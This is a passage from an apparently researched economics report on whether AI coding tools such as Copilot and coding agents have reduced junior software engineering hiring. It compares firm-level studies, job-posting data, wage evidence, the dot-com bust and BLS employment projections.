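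Reviewed firms also changed whom they hired for experienced software engineering jobs. On average, new hires were about 1.3 years further past their bachelor's degrees than before, and they were nearly 5 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. Modestino and Cheng saw a similar rise in the experience employers ask for, which could have come from a surplus of laid-off engineers looking for work. A surplus is a less likely explanation for the change at reviewed firms, because waiting firms could hire from the same surplus.

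Copilot could also have encouraged firms to move work to India by helping engineers there understand code that colleagues elsewhere had written. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of this. Among firms with staff in India, technical hiring fell by about 6 percent there and 3 percent in the firms' home countries. Neither fall was statistically significant, and the Indian estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large shift in either direction.

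### Whether something else happened at the reviews

Firms might review contracts when they set their annual budgets. If they cut hiring then, Raymond and Dillon would wrongly attribute the cuts to Copilot.

To check, they repeated the analysis with each firm's review moved back a year, when no firm could buy Copilot for its engineers. They found no significant fall in hiring after these earlier dates. This offers only limited reassurance about technical hiring as a whole, because the check could follow firms for only two quarters, and most of the fall after the real reviews came in the third and fourth. After two quarters, the estimated fall was about 3 percent in the check and about 5 percent after the real reviews, and neither was clearly different from zero. The check is more convincing for junior software engineers, because the estimated change was close to zero.

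Raymond and Dillon also found that reviewed firms didn't hire fewer accountants. The firms probably would have if they had frozen office hiring or bought general-purpose AI tools for everyone. A freeze across the technical departments is also unlikely, because it should have reduced junior hiring in infrastructure and cybersecurity too.

### How much of the fall in hiring Copilot explains

Technical hiring at the average firm fell by 29 percent, from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This matches the estimated effect of Copilot, but only about half of the firms had bought Copilot by 2024, so it can't explain the whole fall. Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of the fall Copilot caused under three assumptions.

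| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the average effect of a review to every firm | 1.7 | 10% |
| Count only adopters that the reviews persuaded | 3 | 19% |
| Assume every adopter cut hiring as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

They conclude that broader shocks to technical jobs account for at least half of the fall. These shocks may include higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and the 2022 tax change.

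This is probably right, but the 51 percent isn't a strict upper limit. The first firms to buy Copilot may have cut hiring more than those that waited for a review. AI may also have reduced hiring at firms that hadn't bought Copilot. On the other hand, 2022 is a late starting point. Technical hiring was already falling for most of that year, so Copilot's share of the whole decline since the peak is probably smaller.

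A better economy could therefore bring back much of the technical hiring that big firms have cut, even if AI has permanently reduced their need for junior coders. This prediction is less safe because AI tools have changed since mid-2025.

### Large firms, one year and an early tool

On average, the firms in the study are 47 years old and employ about 8,300 people. A startup might respond to cheaper coding by building more products and hiring more engineers.

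The main estimates cover only the first year after a review. Raymond and Dillon can't tell whether managers cut junior hiring because Copilot had saved time or because they expected it to. The cuts might not last if those expectations were too high, or if firms later run short of senior engineers because they trained too few juniors.

The data also end in June 2025, before most companies were using coding agents. Anthropic launched the company version of its agent, Claude Code, that August. Agents can carry out whole tasks, so they could reduce junior hiring further, or begin to affect senior engineers. Copilot's effect on hiring may therefore be a poor guide to AI's effect in late 2026.

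Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. That is a reason for some caution, though a finding that Copilot leaves fewer jobs for beginners is not good publicity for the company.

### Why other studies of firms disagree

Other researchers who compare firms by their use of AI have found results ranging from a clear fall in junior employment to a small rise in entry-level hiring. They identify AI adopters in different ways and measure different outcomes.

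Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had advertised jobs building generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 American firms in their data had posted such jobs. Over the six quarters from early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The study covers all occupations, not just programming.

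As in Raymond and Dillon's study, the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired about 4 fewer juniors a quarter, a fall of about 25 percent, since they hired about 30 people a quarter and roughly half were junior. Hosseini and Lichtinger's figure of about 80 percent is misleading because it divides the drop of 4 by 5.1, the average for all firms, and adopters are much bigger than other firms.

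The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI adoption, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for anyone to work on AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. That's possible, but the cause could also be unrelated to AI. Their better evidence comes from measuring time from each firm's first advertisement for AI work. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that advertisement, and was about 8 percent lower two years after it.

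The study also found that between 2015 and 2021, unexpected interest rate increases did not reduce junior employment at AI adopters more than at other firms. This counts against the explanation that adopters were simply more sensitive to interest rates, though rates rose faster in 2022 than in any of those years.

The Danish evidence seems to point the other way. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked official employment records to surveys about AI chatbots that they carried out in late 2023 and 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had not changed earnings or hours by more than 2 percent, for workers or for workplaces. Employers had created new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and some chatbot users had moved into better-paid occupations.

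A fall in junior coding jobs could easily be too small to show up in these results. At the firms that bought Copilot because of a review, the lost hires came to less than 0.2 percent of all staff per quarter, or under 1 percent after a year. An earlier version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, is stronger evidence against a fall in junior hiring, because it also found no effect in early-career jobs. But the Danish results average over many occupations and cover chatbots in general rather than a tool built for programming.

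Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, compared American job postings from September 2023 to November 2025. Industries that used more AI did not post fewer jobs, and neither did firms that had asked for AI skills in earlier advertisements. Some of these firms posted slightly more.

Liu and Webber's comparison can't reveal much about programmers, because it counts all of a firm's postings together. A bank could replace its ads for junior developers with ads for the same number of salespeople without changing its total. They say that other vacancies may have offset losses in particular occupations. A job posting that asks for AI skills is also a poor sign that a firm's engineers use AI to write code, and firms recruiting AI specialists may be expanding for other reasons.

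The most directly conflicting evidence comes from *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026), which also studied Copilot. It found that firms that adopted Copilot were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month. The increase came mainly from entry-level hires, and new hires listed about 5 percent more skills outside programming.

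The two studies' findings differ partly because Baird and colleagues measured whether a firm hired anyone, while Raymond and Dillon's main results concern how many people it hired. A firm that usually hires 18 technical workers a month could cut that to 12 and still hire someone every month. Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the chance that a firm hired at least one technical worker.

Baird and colleagues also report an association with adoption, but firms that chose Copilot were already hiring more than others before they could buy it. The contract reviews are meant to remove this bias, so Raymond and Dillon's result deserves more weight for large firms.

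Smaller firms could still be different. Baird and colleagues, who work at LinkedIn and GitHub, followed tens of thousands of businesses over six years, according to probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. Many of those businesses must be smaller than the ones Raymond and Dillon studied. A small business may hire its first engineer if Copilot makes it worthwhile to start writing its own software.

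## Whether the rebound in job postings is a recovery, and whether it reaches juniors

Companies have been advertising more software jobs since mid-2025, even though AI coding tools seem to reduce hiring of junior engineers. Indeed Hiring Lab reported in July 2026 that US postings for software jobs had grown almost 15 percent since late February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their early-2020 level.

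More job postings are a recovery only if companies fill them, and they help juniors only if companies are willing to hire beginners. So far, the evidence on both points is fairly discouraging.

### Most of the new postings are for senior engineers

Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent. These shares overlap because many jobs belong to both groups.

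How uneven the growth was depends on how many postings were senior to begin with. Suppose 500 of 1,000 postings were for seniors and the total then rose by 200. With 71 percent of the increase, senior postings would have grown by 142, or 28 percent, and the rest by 58, or 12 percent. If seniors had already made up 71 percent of postings, both groups would have grown at the same rate. Either way, postings below senior level rose, but these include mid-level jobs, so junior postings could still have fallen.

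Entry-level postings on Indeed fell 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose 14.7 percent, according to Indeed figures cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). These figures seem to cover all occupations, not just software.

Other occupations exposed to AI have also generally gone from losing the most postings on Indeed to gaining the most. AI may have begun to create demand for these workers, but occupations whose postings fell a long way also have more room to rebound, whatever caused the fall.

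Texas data show no such reversal. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article from 2026, followed firms that advertised jobs before and after ChatGPT's release. Firms more exposed to AI had cut their postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. The gap was still widening months after software postings had begun to rise. The study covers every kind of exposed work, so software postings may have recovered while postings for other office jobs kept declining.

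Software's share of all postings has also risen in most of the large developed economies that Indeed tracks, but not in Germany or France. This makes the 2025 American tax cut a less likely cause, since it can't explain increases in other countries. The rise has been most consistent in English-speaking countries, perhaps because companies there adopted coding agents earlier. Software's share can also rise because other postings fall, as they did in the United States.

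### Openings at technology companies have levelled off

Data Rachitsky published in November 2026 are less encouraging. TrueUp, which tracks openings at technology companies worldwide, found that open engineering jobs grew 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and only 2.5 percent in the latest year. Fewer engineering jobs were open in November than in March. Openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, were at their highest in nearly four years, so companies did not seem to be cutting back on new products in general.

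Indeed's index stood at about 79 in August 2023, according to Boot.dev, and kept falling until May 2025, even as TrueUp's count grew quickly in 2024. Technology companies may have recovered first, followed by banks and other employers. Finance and insurance firms were among those advertising more jobs in October 2026, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026). If technology companies do lead, their plateau could be an early sign that Indeed's index will level off too.

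Hiring looks worse than either measure of openings. Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes among 124 million professionals, counted about 113,000 software engineers hired in the United States between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. The number has fallen every year since that peak. But LinkedIn's hiring rate for software engineers rose slightly at the end of 2025, so the decline may be nearly over.

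### Why openings can rise while hiring falls

Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44 percent and hires have fallen 17 percent, according to Rachitsky. This is possible because openings are a count at one moment, while hires accumulate over time:

open jobs = new openings per month × months each one stays open

Job openings can rise while hiring falls if jobs take longer to fill. Suppose companies open 100 engineering jobs a month and fill each in two months, so that 200 are open at any time. If they cut back to 83 new jobs a month but take three and a half months to fill each, about 290 are open. Openings have risen 45 percent and hiring has fallen 17 percent, almost exactly as in Rachitsky's data. The comparison in the real data is rougher, because the openings are worldwide and the hires are American. Companies also cancel some openings without hiring anyone.

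Rachitsky thinks companies are finding it harder to hire great engineers. A general shortage of engineers is unlikely, though. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses career data, reports more experienced candidates per tech opening than at any time in the last decade.

Employers and applicants may have trouble finding each other. Gergely Orosz (2026), in *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, reports that many employers have given up on unsolicited applications because they get too many written by AI, some from bogus candidates. Meanwhile, experienced engineers complain that employers ignore them. Jobs could therefore stay open for months even with plenty of qualified people looking.

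Openings for technology recruiters are a more hopeful sign. They have risen by nearly 300 percent since mid-2023, and companies usually hire recruiters before engineers. But the increase is from a low point after the layoffs, and some companies may want recruiters mainly to sort through the large number of applications.

### Whether coding agents caused the rebound

Indeed measures the rebound in job postings starting in late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its agent Claude Code. It does not claim that the launch caused the rebound, but calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored".

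The timing is less striking than it seems, because software postings kept falling for almost three months after the launch. People who doubt that ChatGPT caused the slump point out that postings began to fall before it came out, and the same scepticism is appropriate here. Companies might have needed a few months to try the new tools, which could explain the delay, but agents were still doing little of the work when postings began to rise. According to Tech Times UK, agents were involved in one in three proposed code changes on GitHub in October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

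Job postings at technology companies are stronger evidence against agents as the main cause of the rebound. Engineering openings there grew fastest in 2024, before Claude Code existed, and growth slowed as agents spread. If agents were making companies want many more engineers, we would expect growth to speed up, especially at technology companies, which probably adopted agents first.

Agents could still have contributed to the rebound by making more software projects worth paying for, which is the Jevons argument. But the delayed effect of the 2024 interest rate cuts could also have contributed, as could an ordinary bounce after three years of decline.

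### How much depends on AI investment

Part of the rebound would probably disappear if investors lost interest in AI. Indeed's index rose by about 13 points between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title account for about 5 of those points. Without those jobs, the index would have reached roughly 69 instead of 74, so more than half of the rebound would remain.

This is only a rough guide to how much depends on AI money. AI companies also hire engineers whose titles don't mention AI, which would make the true share larger. But employers can also add "AI" to the title of a job they would have advertised anyway.

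Some of these jobs involve using AI rather than building it. Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, said businesses want people who can fit AI tools into everyday work, according to Tech Times UK. SignalFire found that the share of engineering jobs held by "forward-deployed" engineers, who help customers install and use AI, had risen by 30 percent since ChatGPT's release. The share held by front-end engineers, who build the parts of a program that users see, fell by about 25 percent. Demand for people who install AI could outlast an investment boom, because businesses would still have the tools.

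SignalFire thinks many companies with recent layoffs are moving money from staff into AI infrastructure, so less AI investment might even help some other engineers.

### What juniors know and what seniors know

Senior hiring could recover even if junior hiring does not, if AI can replace what juniors know but not what seniors know. Economists distinguish codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. The rules of a programming language are codified. The knowledge that a small change to the billing system tends to break the tax reports is usually tacit, because nobody has written it down.

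*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a 2026 Dallas Fed article by Davis, explains why the same tool can hurt new graduates and help senior engineers. Work that needs only textbook knowledge is the most expert work a new graduate can offer, but it is the routine part of a senior engineer's job. An AI tool that writes standard code therefore competes with the graduate, but gives the senior engineer more time for work that needs judgment.

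The Stanford payroll data fit this explanation. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

As with the rest of the study, education could be the real explanation, because occupations that depend on codified knowledge employ many graduates.

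Tacit knowledge may not protect senior engineers forever, either. *The Capability Transfer* counts corrected drafts and logged decisions as part of the codified material that language models work with. A senior engineer who corrects an agent's code and explains why is writing down some knowledge that used to be tacit.

### Whether experience now pays more

If AI makes experience more valuable, experienced workers' pay should rise relative to beginners'. Davis found that average weekly pay in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most coders, had risen 16.7 percent since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. Employment in the industry fell 5 percent over the same period.

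The loss of low-paid juniors can explain only a little of this. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers are juniors earning $60,000 and the others earn $100,000. If five juniors lose their jobs, employment falls 5 percent, but average pay rises by less than 2 percent. Replacing juniors with seniors would raise average pay more. But the industry figure is a poor guide to software engineers' pay, because it covers all the industry's workers, including managers and salespeople. In the official data on occupations, developers' pay has grown more slowly than average.

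Davis then compared 205 occupations by their experience premium, meaning how much more experienced workers earn than beginners. The median premium was 40 percent. It was below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and above 100 percent for lawyers. On its own, AI exposure had no relationship with wage growth since 2022, but it did once Davis took the premium into account. For an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the estimates imply:

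change in yearly wage growth = −0.28 + 0.0058 × experience premium

With no premium, wage growth is 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium of 40 percent, the difference is close to zero. It turns positive at a premium of about 49 percent and reaches 0.2 points in the tenth of occupations with the highest premiums.

Davis concludes that experience is becoming more valuable in exposed occupations. The regression supports this only indirectly, since it shows that wages grew faster where experience already paid well, not that the premium for experience rose.

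In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) used American household survey data from 2018 to June 2026 to estimate how much an extra year of schooling or experience added to pay before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes software developers, with the least exposed quarter.

They expected schooling to lose value because AI supplies similar knowledge. For example, if a worker has 10 units of codified knowledge, a year of study that adds 1 unit increases the knowledge available for the job by 10 percent. If an AI tool supplies another 10 units, the same year increases it by only 5 percent.

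| One more year of | Change in how much it adds to pay, in percentage points (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | No clear change |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 |

The first years of experience became more valuable (second row), but later years became less valuable. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that some of what older workers know is tied to technology that AI is replacing. Experience here means years since leaving education, including any spent out of work.

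Added up year by year, the changes widened the pay gap between someone with ten years' experience and a new entrant by only about 2 percent. Experienced workers didn't clearly gain in absolute terms. A graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3 percent less than if their pay had followed the pattern in unexposed occupations. AI may therefore have hurt experienced workers too, but less than beginners.

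### Who trains the next senior engineers

Companies can't hire only senior engineers forever, because every senior was once a junior. But each company can save money by leaving the training to others. In the table's invented example, a trained engineer's work is worth $30,000 a year more than their pay, and this lasts for three years, but half leave for another employer as soon as they are trained.

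| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's pay over two years | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of the junior's work | $180,000 | $130,000 |
| Net cost of training | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Company's average gain afterwards | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Gain to all employers together | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Training a junior pays for itself before AI, but AI makes the junior's work worth less, so the company loses $25,000 on average. Employers as a group would still gain $20,000 from each junior trained, but no single company has a reason to start training them.

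Juniors could solve the problem by accepting lower pay while they learn. In the example, a cut of $12,500 a year would let the company break even. Starting pay has not fallen by that much, perhaps because companies would rather hire nobody than offer a salary that attracts weak applicants.

Companies could also keep more of the people they train. SignalFire estimates that engineer turnover at 12 large technology companies is only about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a company would still employ 83 percent of its juniors after two years. Fear of losing trained engineers is therefore not an obvious reason for these companies to stop hiring graduates, although juniors probably leave more often than average.

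SignalFire warns that the industry could run short of experienced leaders in five to ten years. A general shortage of seniors would probably build up slowly. Suppose engineers become senior after five years and then work for another 35. If companies hired half the usual number of juniors for four years, the industry would eventually be missing two years' worth of seniors, or about 6 percent of the total. The shortage would be larger if many engineers left the profession early or if demand for seniors grew quickly. It would also keep growing as long as junior hiring stayed low.

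### What South Korean engineers report

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. Most of the seniors said that seniors now use AI for the small tasks they used to give to juniors, which the researchers call absorption. A startup founder who had let many juniors go in 2025 noticed no effect on productivity, and asked what a junior could do "better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription".

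The same founder had learned the trade by writing code to order, testing and debugging. Seniors acquired much of their judgment by making mistakes on work like this. One senior told the researchers that a senior is someone who knows how work should *not* be done. A student reported having seen only good examples and so not knowing what bad ones look like. This judgment matters more as AI makes code easier to write, because people still have to check it.

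Students were also missing this kind of practice at university. One wanted to do assignments without AI, but gave up because everyone else was using it to get nearly perfect scores. He later earned the same grade in two similar courses, but thought he had learned much more in the one where he did the work himself. In the other, he felt he had mainly got better at using ChatGPT.

Yu and Moon think the problem persists because the people who could fix it don't bear the consequences. Seniors tended to assume that juniors would gain hands-on experience somewhere, even as they described those opportunities disappearing. The founder called the question of who would become the next senior a serious problem that nobody had a solution to.

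One senior at a large company disagreed, reporting that juniors' work and what they learned had hardly changed. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at big firms. Another senior's team has newcomers start by fixing something as small as a missing full stop and taking the fix through review and release. The tasks then get bigger, until the newcomers have to find problems themselves.

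These interviews help explain how juniors might lose their chance to learn, but they can't show how often it happens. The researchers recruited all 14 people through their own contacts, and none of the eight juniors had started a permanent job. South Korea is also an extreme case, because workers there use AI almost twice as much as Americans do and its large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting juniors in annual groups.

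### Whether junior hiring is coming back

At large American technology companies, senior hiring may already have recovered without a recovery in junior hiring. SignalFire found that 12 of these companies were hiring 11 percent fewer engineers than in 2019, but about 65 percent fewer new graduates. If a company hired 100 engineers in 2019, including 20 graduates, the same changes would mean it now hires 89, including 7 graduates. Its hiring of experienced engineers would have risen slightly, from 80 to 82. The graduate figure seems to cover all jobs, however, so the split for engineers could be different. Early-stage startups were hiring 7 percent more engineers than in 2019 but about 76 percent fewer graduates.

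National data also show young workers falling behind. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the household survey up to September 2026. It found that young people's employment in highly exposed jobs had fallen around 12 percent relative to their employment in other jobs, after adjusting for the same difference among older workers. But the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed, so employers had not stopped hiring them.

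World Economic Forum (2026) data from LinkedIn provide the best evidence against entry-level workers being shut out permanently. By January 2026, the share of entry-level roles had largely returned to its historical norm after three years of decline. Outside clinical health care, hiring patterns were also similar in jobs with high and low AI exposure. But LinkedIn's separate figures for software engineers still showed much weaker hiring at entry level, so the outlook is less encouraging for young programmers than for young people in general.

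Even if juniors keep their usual share of hiring, they get fewer jobs when total hiring falls. According to LinkedIn (2026), hiring of entry-level workers fell 6 percent in the year to the winter of 2025–26, and hiring of middle managers fell even more, by 10 percent.

Some companies have decided to train juniors anyway. In February 2026, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring, including software developers (Munis, 2026, *Gen Zers are paying the price for lack of experience*). Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, expects that the most successful companies in three to five years will be those that hired beginners now. If she is right, IBM's competitors will have to do the same or pay more for people IBM has trained. Recruitment platforms had already reported a "junior rebound" in late 2025 (Orosz, 2025, *Tech jobs market 2025, part 3*). But one company's plan and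 a few platforms' impressions are weak evidence compared with the hiring data.

Other junior jobs may be appearing at employers that data on large technology companies don't cover. The Associated Press reports that universities say most computing graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. One graduate sent hundreds of unsuccessful applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI to its staff. CBS News reported in April 2026 that "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job for young workers. Such jobs could replace some of the lost programming jobs, but a new graduate at a small firm may have no senior engineer to learn from.

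Juniors may also be competing with experienced people who need work. *The Capability Transfer* reports that workers with more than ten years' experience were the largest group applying for entry-level roles on Indeed. As companies hire these people into senior jobs, juniors should face less competition, so a recovery in senior hiring could eventually reach them, though slowly in an economy with little hiring. *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*, a 2026 Dallas Fed article by Cheremukhin and Rincker, points out that national figures can hide how much applicants' prospects depend on whether they already have a job.

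But competition from experienced applicants probably isn't the whole problem. Atkinson and Yamco found that young people entering the workforce were about as likely as before to find a job straight away in the least exposed occupations. In the most exposed occupations, the rate fell by more than 3 percentage points between November 2023 and late 2025. They compared this with earlier business cycles and concluded that it was not a typical cyclical pattern.

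## What past slumps and official forecasts can tell

Demand for software engineers in the United States also slumped in the early 2000s. In the late 1990s, investors had put large sums into internet companies, and businesses had paid programmers to fix old programs that might misread the year 2000. Both sources of work shrank sharply soon after 2000. The recovery that followed was slower and less complete than people tend to remember when they cite it as a reason to expect today's slump to end.

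### The dot-com bust

The table gives the number of full-time employees in each group, using household survey figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*.

| Year | Software developers | Computer programmers | All computer and mathematical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 707,000 | 689,000 | 3,051,000 |
| 2002 | 674,000 | 568,000 | 2,778,000 |
| 2003 | 701,000 | 492,000 | 2,790,000 |
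| 2004 | 757,000 | 516,000 | 2,793,000 |
| 2007 | 872,000 | 485,000 | 3,117,000 |
| 2010 | 973,000 | 429,000 | 3,202,000 |
| 2019 | 1,714,000 | 425,000 | 4,947,000 |

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of developers fell only 5 percent from its 2001 peak and passed that peak in 2004. Computer and mathematical jobs as a whole fell 9 percent and took until 2007 to recover. Programmer jobs fell 29 percent in three years and never recovered. By 2025 there were 352,000 programmers, about half as many as in 2000.

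Some programmers probably became developers without changing their work, so the total for the two occupations is more informative than either alone. It fell from 1.40 million in 2000 to 1.19 million in 2003 and didn't pass its old level until 2008. Then the financial crisis hit, and in 2010 the total was 1.40 million, about the same as ten years earlier. By 2019 it had grown by more than half.

A different official count shows a faster recovery. Workforce's *Forecasts Differ on the Scope of U.S. Offshoring* reports that 11 IT occupations had more than 3 million jobs in May 2004, already more than in 2000.

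Programmers' unemployment rate rose from 1.7 percent in 2000 to 6.5 percent in 2002 and was still 6.7 percent in 2004, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Unemployment rate, by occupation* (2006). The rate for all workers in 2004 was 5.5 percent. But unemployment across all computer and mathematical jobs had already fallen from 5.5 percent in 2003 to 4.2 percent in 2004, according to Infoplease's *Unemployment Rate by Occupation, 2000–2004, and by Sex, 2004*.

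The present slump looks different from the one in 2001 because employment has held up. Full-time employment in computer and mathematical jobs grew 10 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, despite a dip in 2024. People who already have these jobs have done much better than such workers did then.

Experts couldn't agree on the cause of the earlier slump while it was happening, either. In *An Overview of Past and Projected Employment Changes*, Commerce Department analyst Sargent (2004) listed the dot-com crash, the end of work on the year 2000 problem, the September 11 attacks, lower corporate spending on IT, the recession, higher productivity and offshoring as possible causes, but thought the effect of each was still uncertain. Programmers' pay rose 2.2 percent between 2000 and 2002 while employers cut 13.8 percent of programmer jobs, so steady pay today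 is weak evidence that demand is healthy.

Spending on software recovered before jobs did. By 2004, spending was above its 2000 peak, but employment in software industries was still well below its own peak, according to the think tank EPI. EPI thought rising productivity explained a good part of the gap, and offshoring perhaps some of the rest.

Student numbers took the longest to recover. The number of computing degrees awarded each year kept rising until 2004, because students who had enrolled during the boom were still graduating, and then fell by more than a third in five years. In 2013–14 it was still below its 2004 peak, though the United States by then had 60 percent more developers than in 2001.

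### What people expected offshoring to do

In 2004 many people thought programming jobs were leaving for good. Forrester, a research firm, predicted that 830,000 American service jobs would move abroad by the end of 2005 and 3.4 million by 2015. Its research director, John McCarthy, expected the moves to speed up between 2005 and 2015, according to Datamation's *Nearly 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore*. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs could be done from abroad within a decade or two.

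Between 2004 and 2015, the number of full-time software developers in the United States grew by 70 percent, and computer and mathematical jobs grew by 44 percent. The number of programmers fell by 13 percent, which fits the common view at the time that routine coding was the easiest work to send abroad.

Forrester's forecast may still have been roughly right. Moving 3.4 million jobs abroad by 2015 meant losing about 250,000 a year after 2003, and an economy with well over 100 million jobs can replace that many. The mistake was to assume that jobs moving abroad would leave fewer at home. Blinder was careful about this. Like today's AI exposure scores, his percentages were not estimates of how many jobs would actually be lost.

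Offshoring is an imperfect precedent for AI, however. As more companies hired abroad, pay there rose, which made moving jobs less attractive. AI tools, by contrast, have been getting both cheaper and better.

### Young workers in earlier slumps

Young workers in AI-exposed jobs have fallen behind like this before, which makes AI a less obvious explanation this time. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen ranked industries by AI exposure and examined the same industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. They used the same official employer records as Tucker, for the 21 states whose data go back far enough.

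| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline of young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

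The last row compares young workers in exposed industries with those in other industries, then divides the result by the same comparison for older workers. For the latest period, this gives (0.87 ÷ 1.09) ÷ (1.02 ÷ 1.07), or about 0.84, a decline of 16 percent. The three declines are similar in size, though Meng and Chen did not formally test whether they were equal.

This seriously weakens the argument that AI must be responsible because the pattern is new. Generative AI can't have caused the first two declines, so an ordinary slump can produce a gap this large. (The comparison is between industries, so it can't show whether young programmers in particular fared the same way.)

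The present decline is still unusual in two respects. Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both earlier slumps, but this time it rose slightly, though too little to distinguish from zero. The decline has also come without a general recession. Meng and Chen calculated the same measure for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession. Nearly all the results lay between a decline of 8 percent and a gain of 9 percent, and the median was a gain of about 6 percent, so the measure usually rose for young workers in these industries outside the recession.

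Another test gave a less clear result. Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, and about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The gap may therefore have more to do with which sectors are exposed, such as finance and professional services, than with AI exposure itself.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that AI may be playing a meaningful role, partly because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The earlier slumps make this argument less persuasive, because young workers in exposed industries were still far behind in early 2004, more than two years after the 2001 recession ended. A gap can therefore persist after its cause has ended, although this explains a growing gap less well.

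### How the government projects jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes projections of employment in each occupation ten years ahead. It first projects the labour force and the size of the economy, then how much each industry will produce and how many people it will need. Finally, it multiplies each industry's employment by the share of its workers in each occupation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections*:

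jobs in an occupation = (employment in industry 1 × occupation's share) + (employment in industry 2 × occupation's share) + …

Suppose banks employ 1 million people, of whom 5 percent are developers. If the bureau expects bank employment to grow by 4 percent and developers' share of it to rise to 5.5 percent, it projects 57,200 developers, up 14 percent from 50,000.

AI enters the calculation mostly through these shares, which analysts adjust when they have convincing evidence of a lasting change. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowers the share of sales managers at car dealers because more people are buying cars online. The bureau's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* says that AI makes programming more productive and lets people in other occupations do some of it, which should reduce the need for developers, but that cheaper software may increase demand. The bureau expects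 occupations focused on design to do better than those focused on production, which is why it projects growth for developers and decline for programmers.

The method works best when the economy changes slowly. It assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace. If technology advances much faster, the method is "unlikely to yield reasonable results", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The bureau accepts that AI could raise productivity more in some industries than in others, but leaves this out because it has no data on how much.

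It also assumes full employment in the final year, 2035, and therefore that any ordinary downturn will be over by then. So the projections can't help settle whether the software slump is temporary.

### The projections for developers are falling

The table covers software developers alone because earlier figures often do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest projection is often quoted as 10 percent growth, but that figure is for "software developers, quality assurance analysts, and testers". The first projection in the table comes from the bureau's *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). The second comes from its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), with job counts from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The third comes from the bureau's latest profile of the occupation.

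| Period | Developers at the start | Projected at the end | Growth | Growth, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | 17.9% | 4.0% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | 10.2% | 3.5% |

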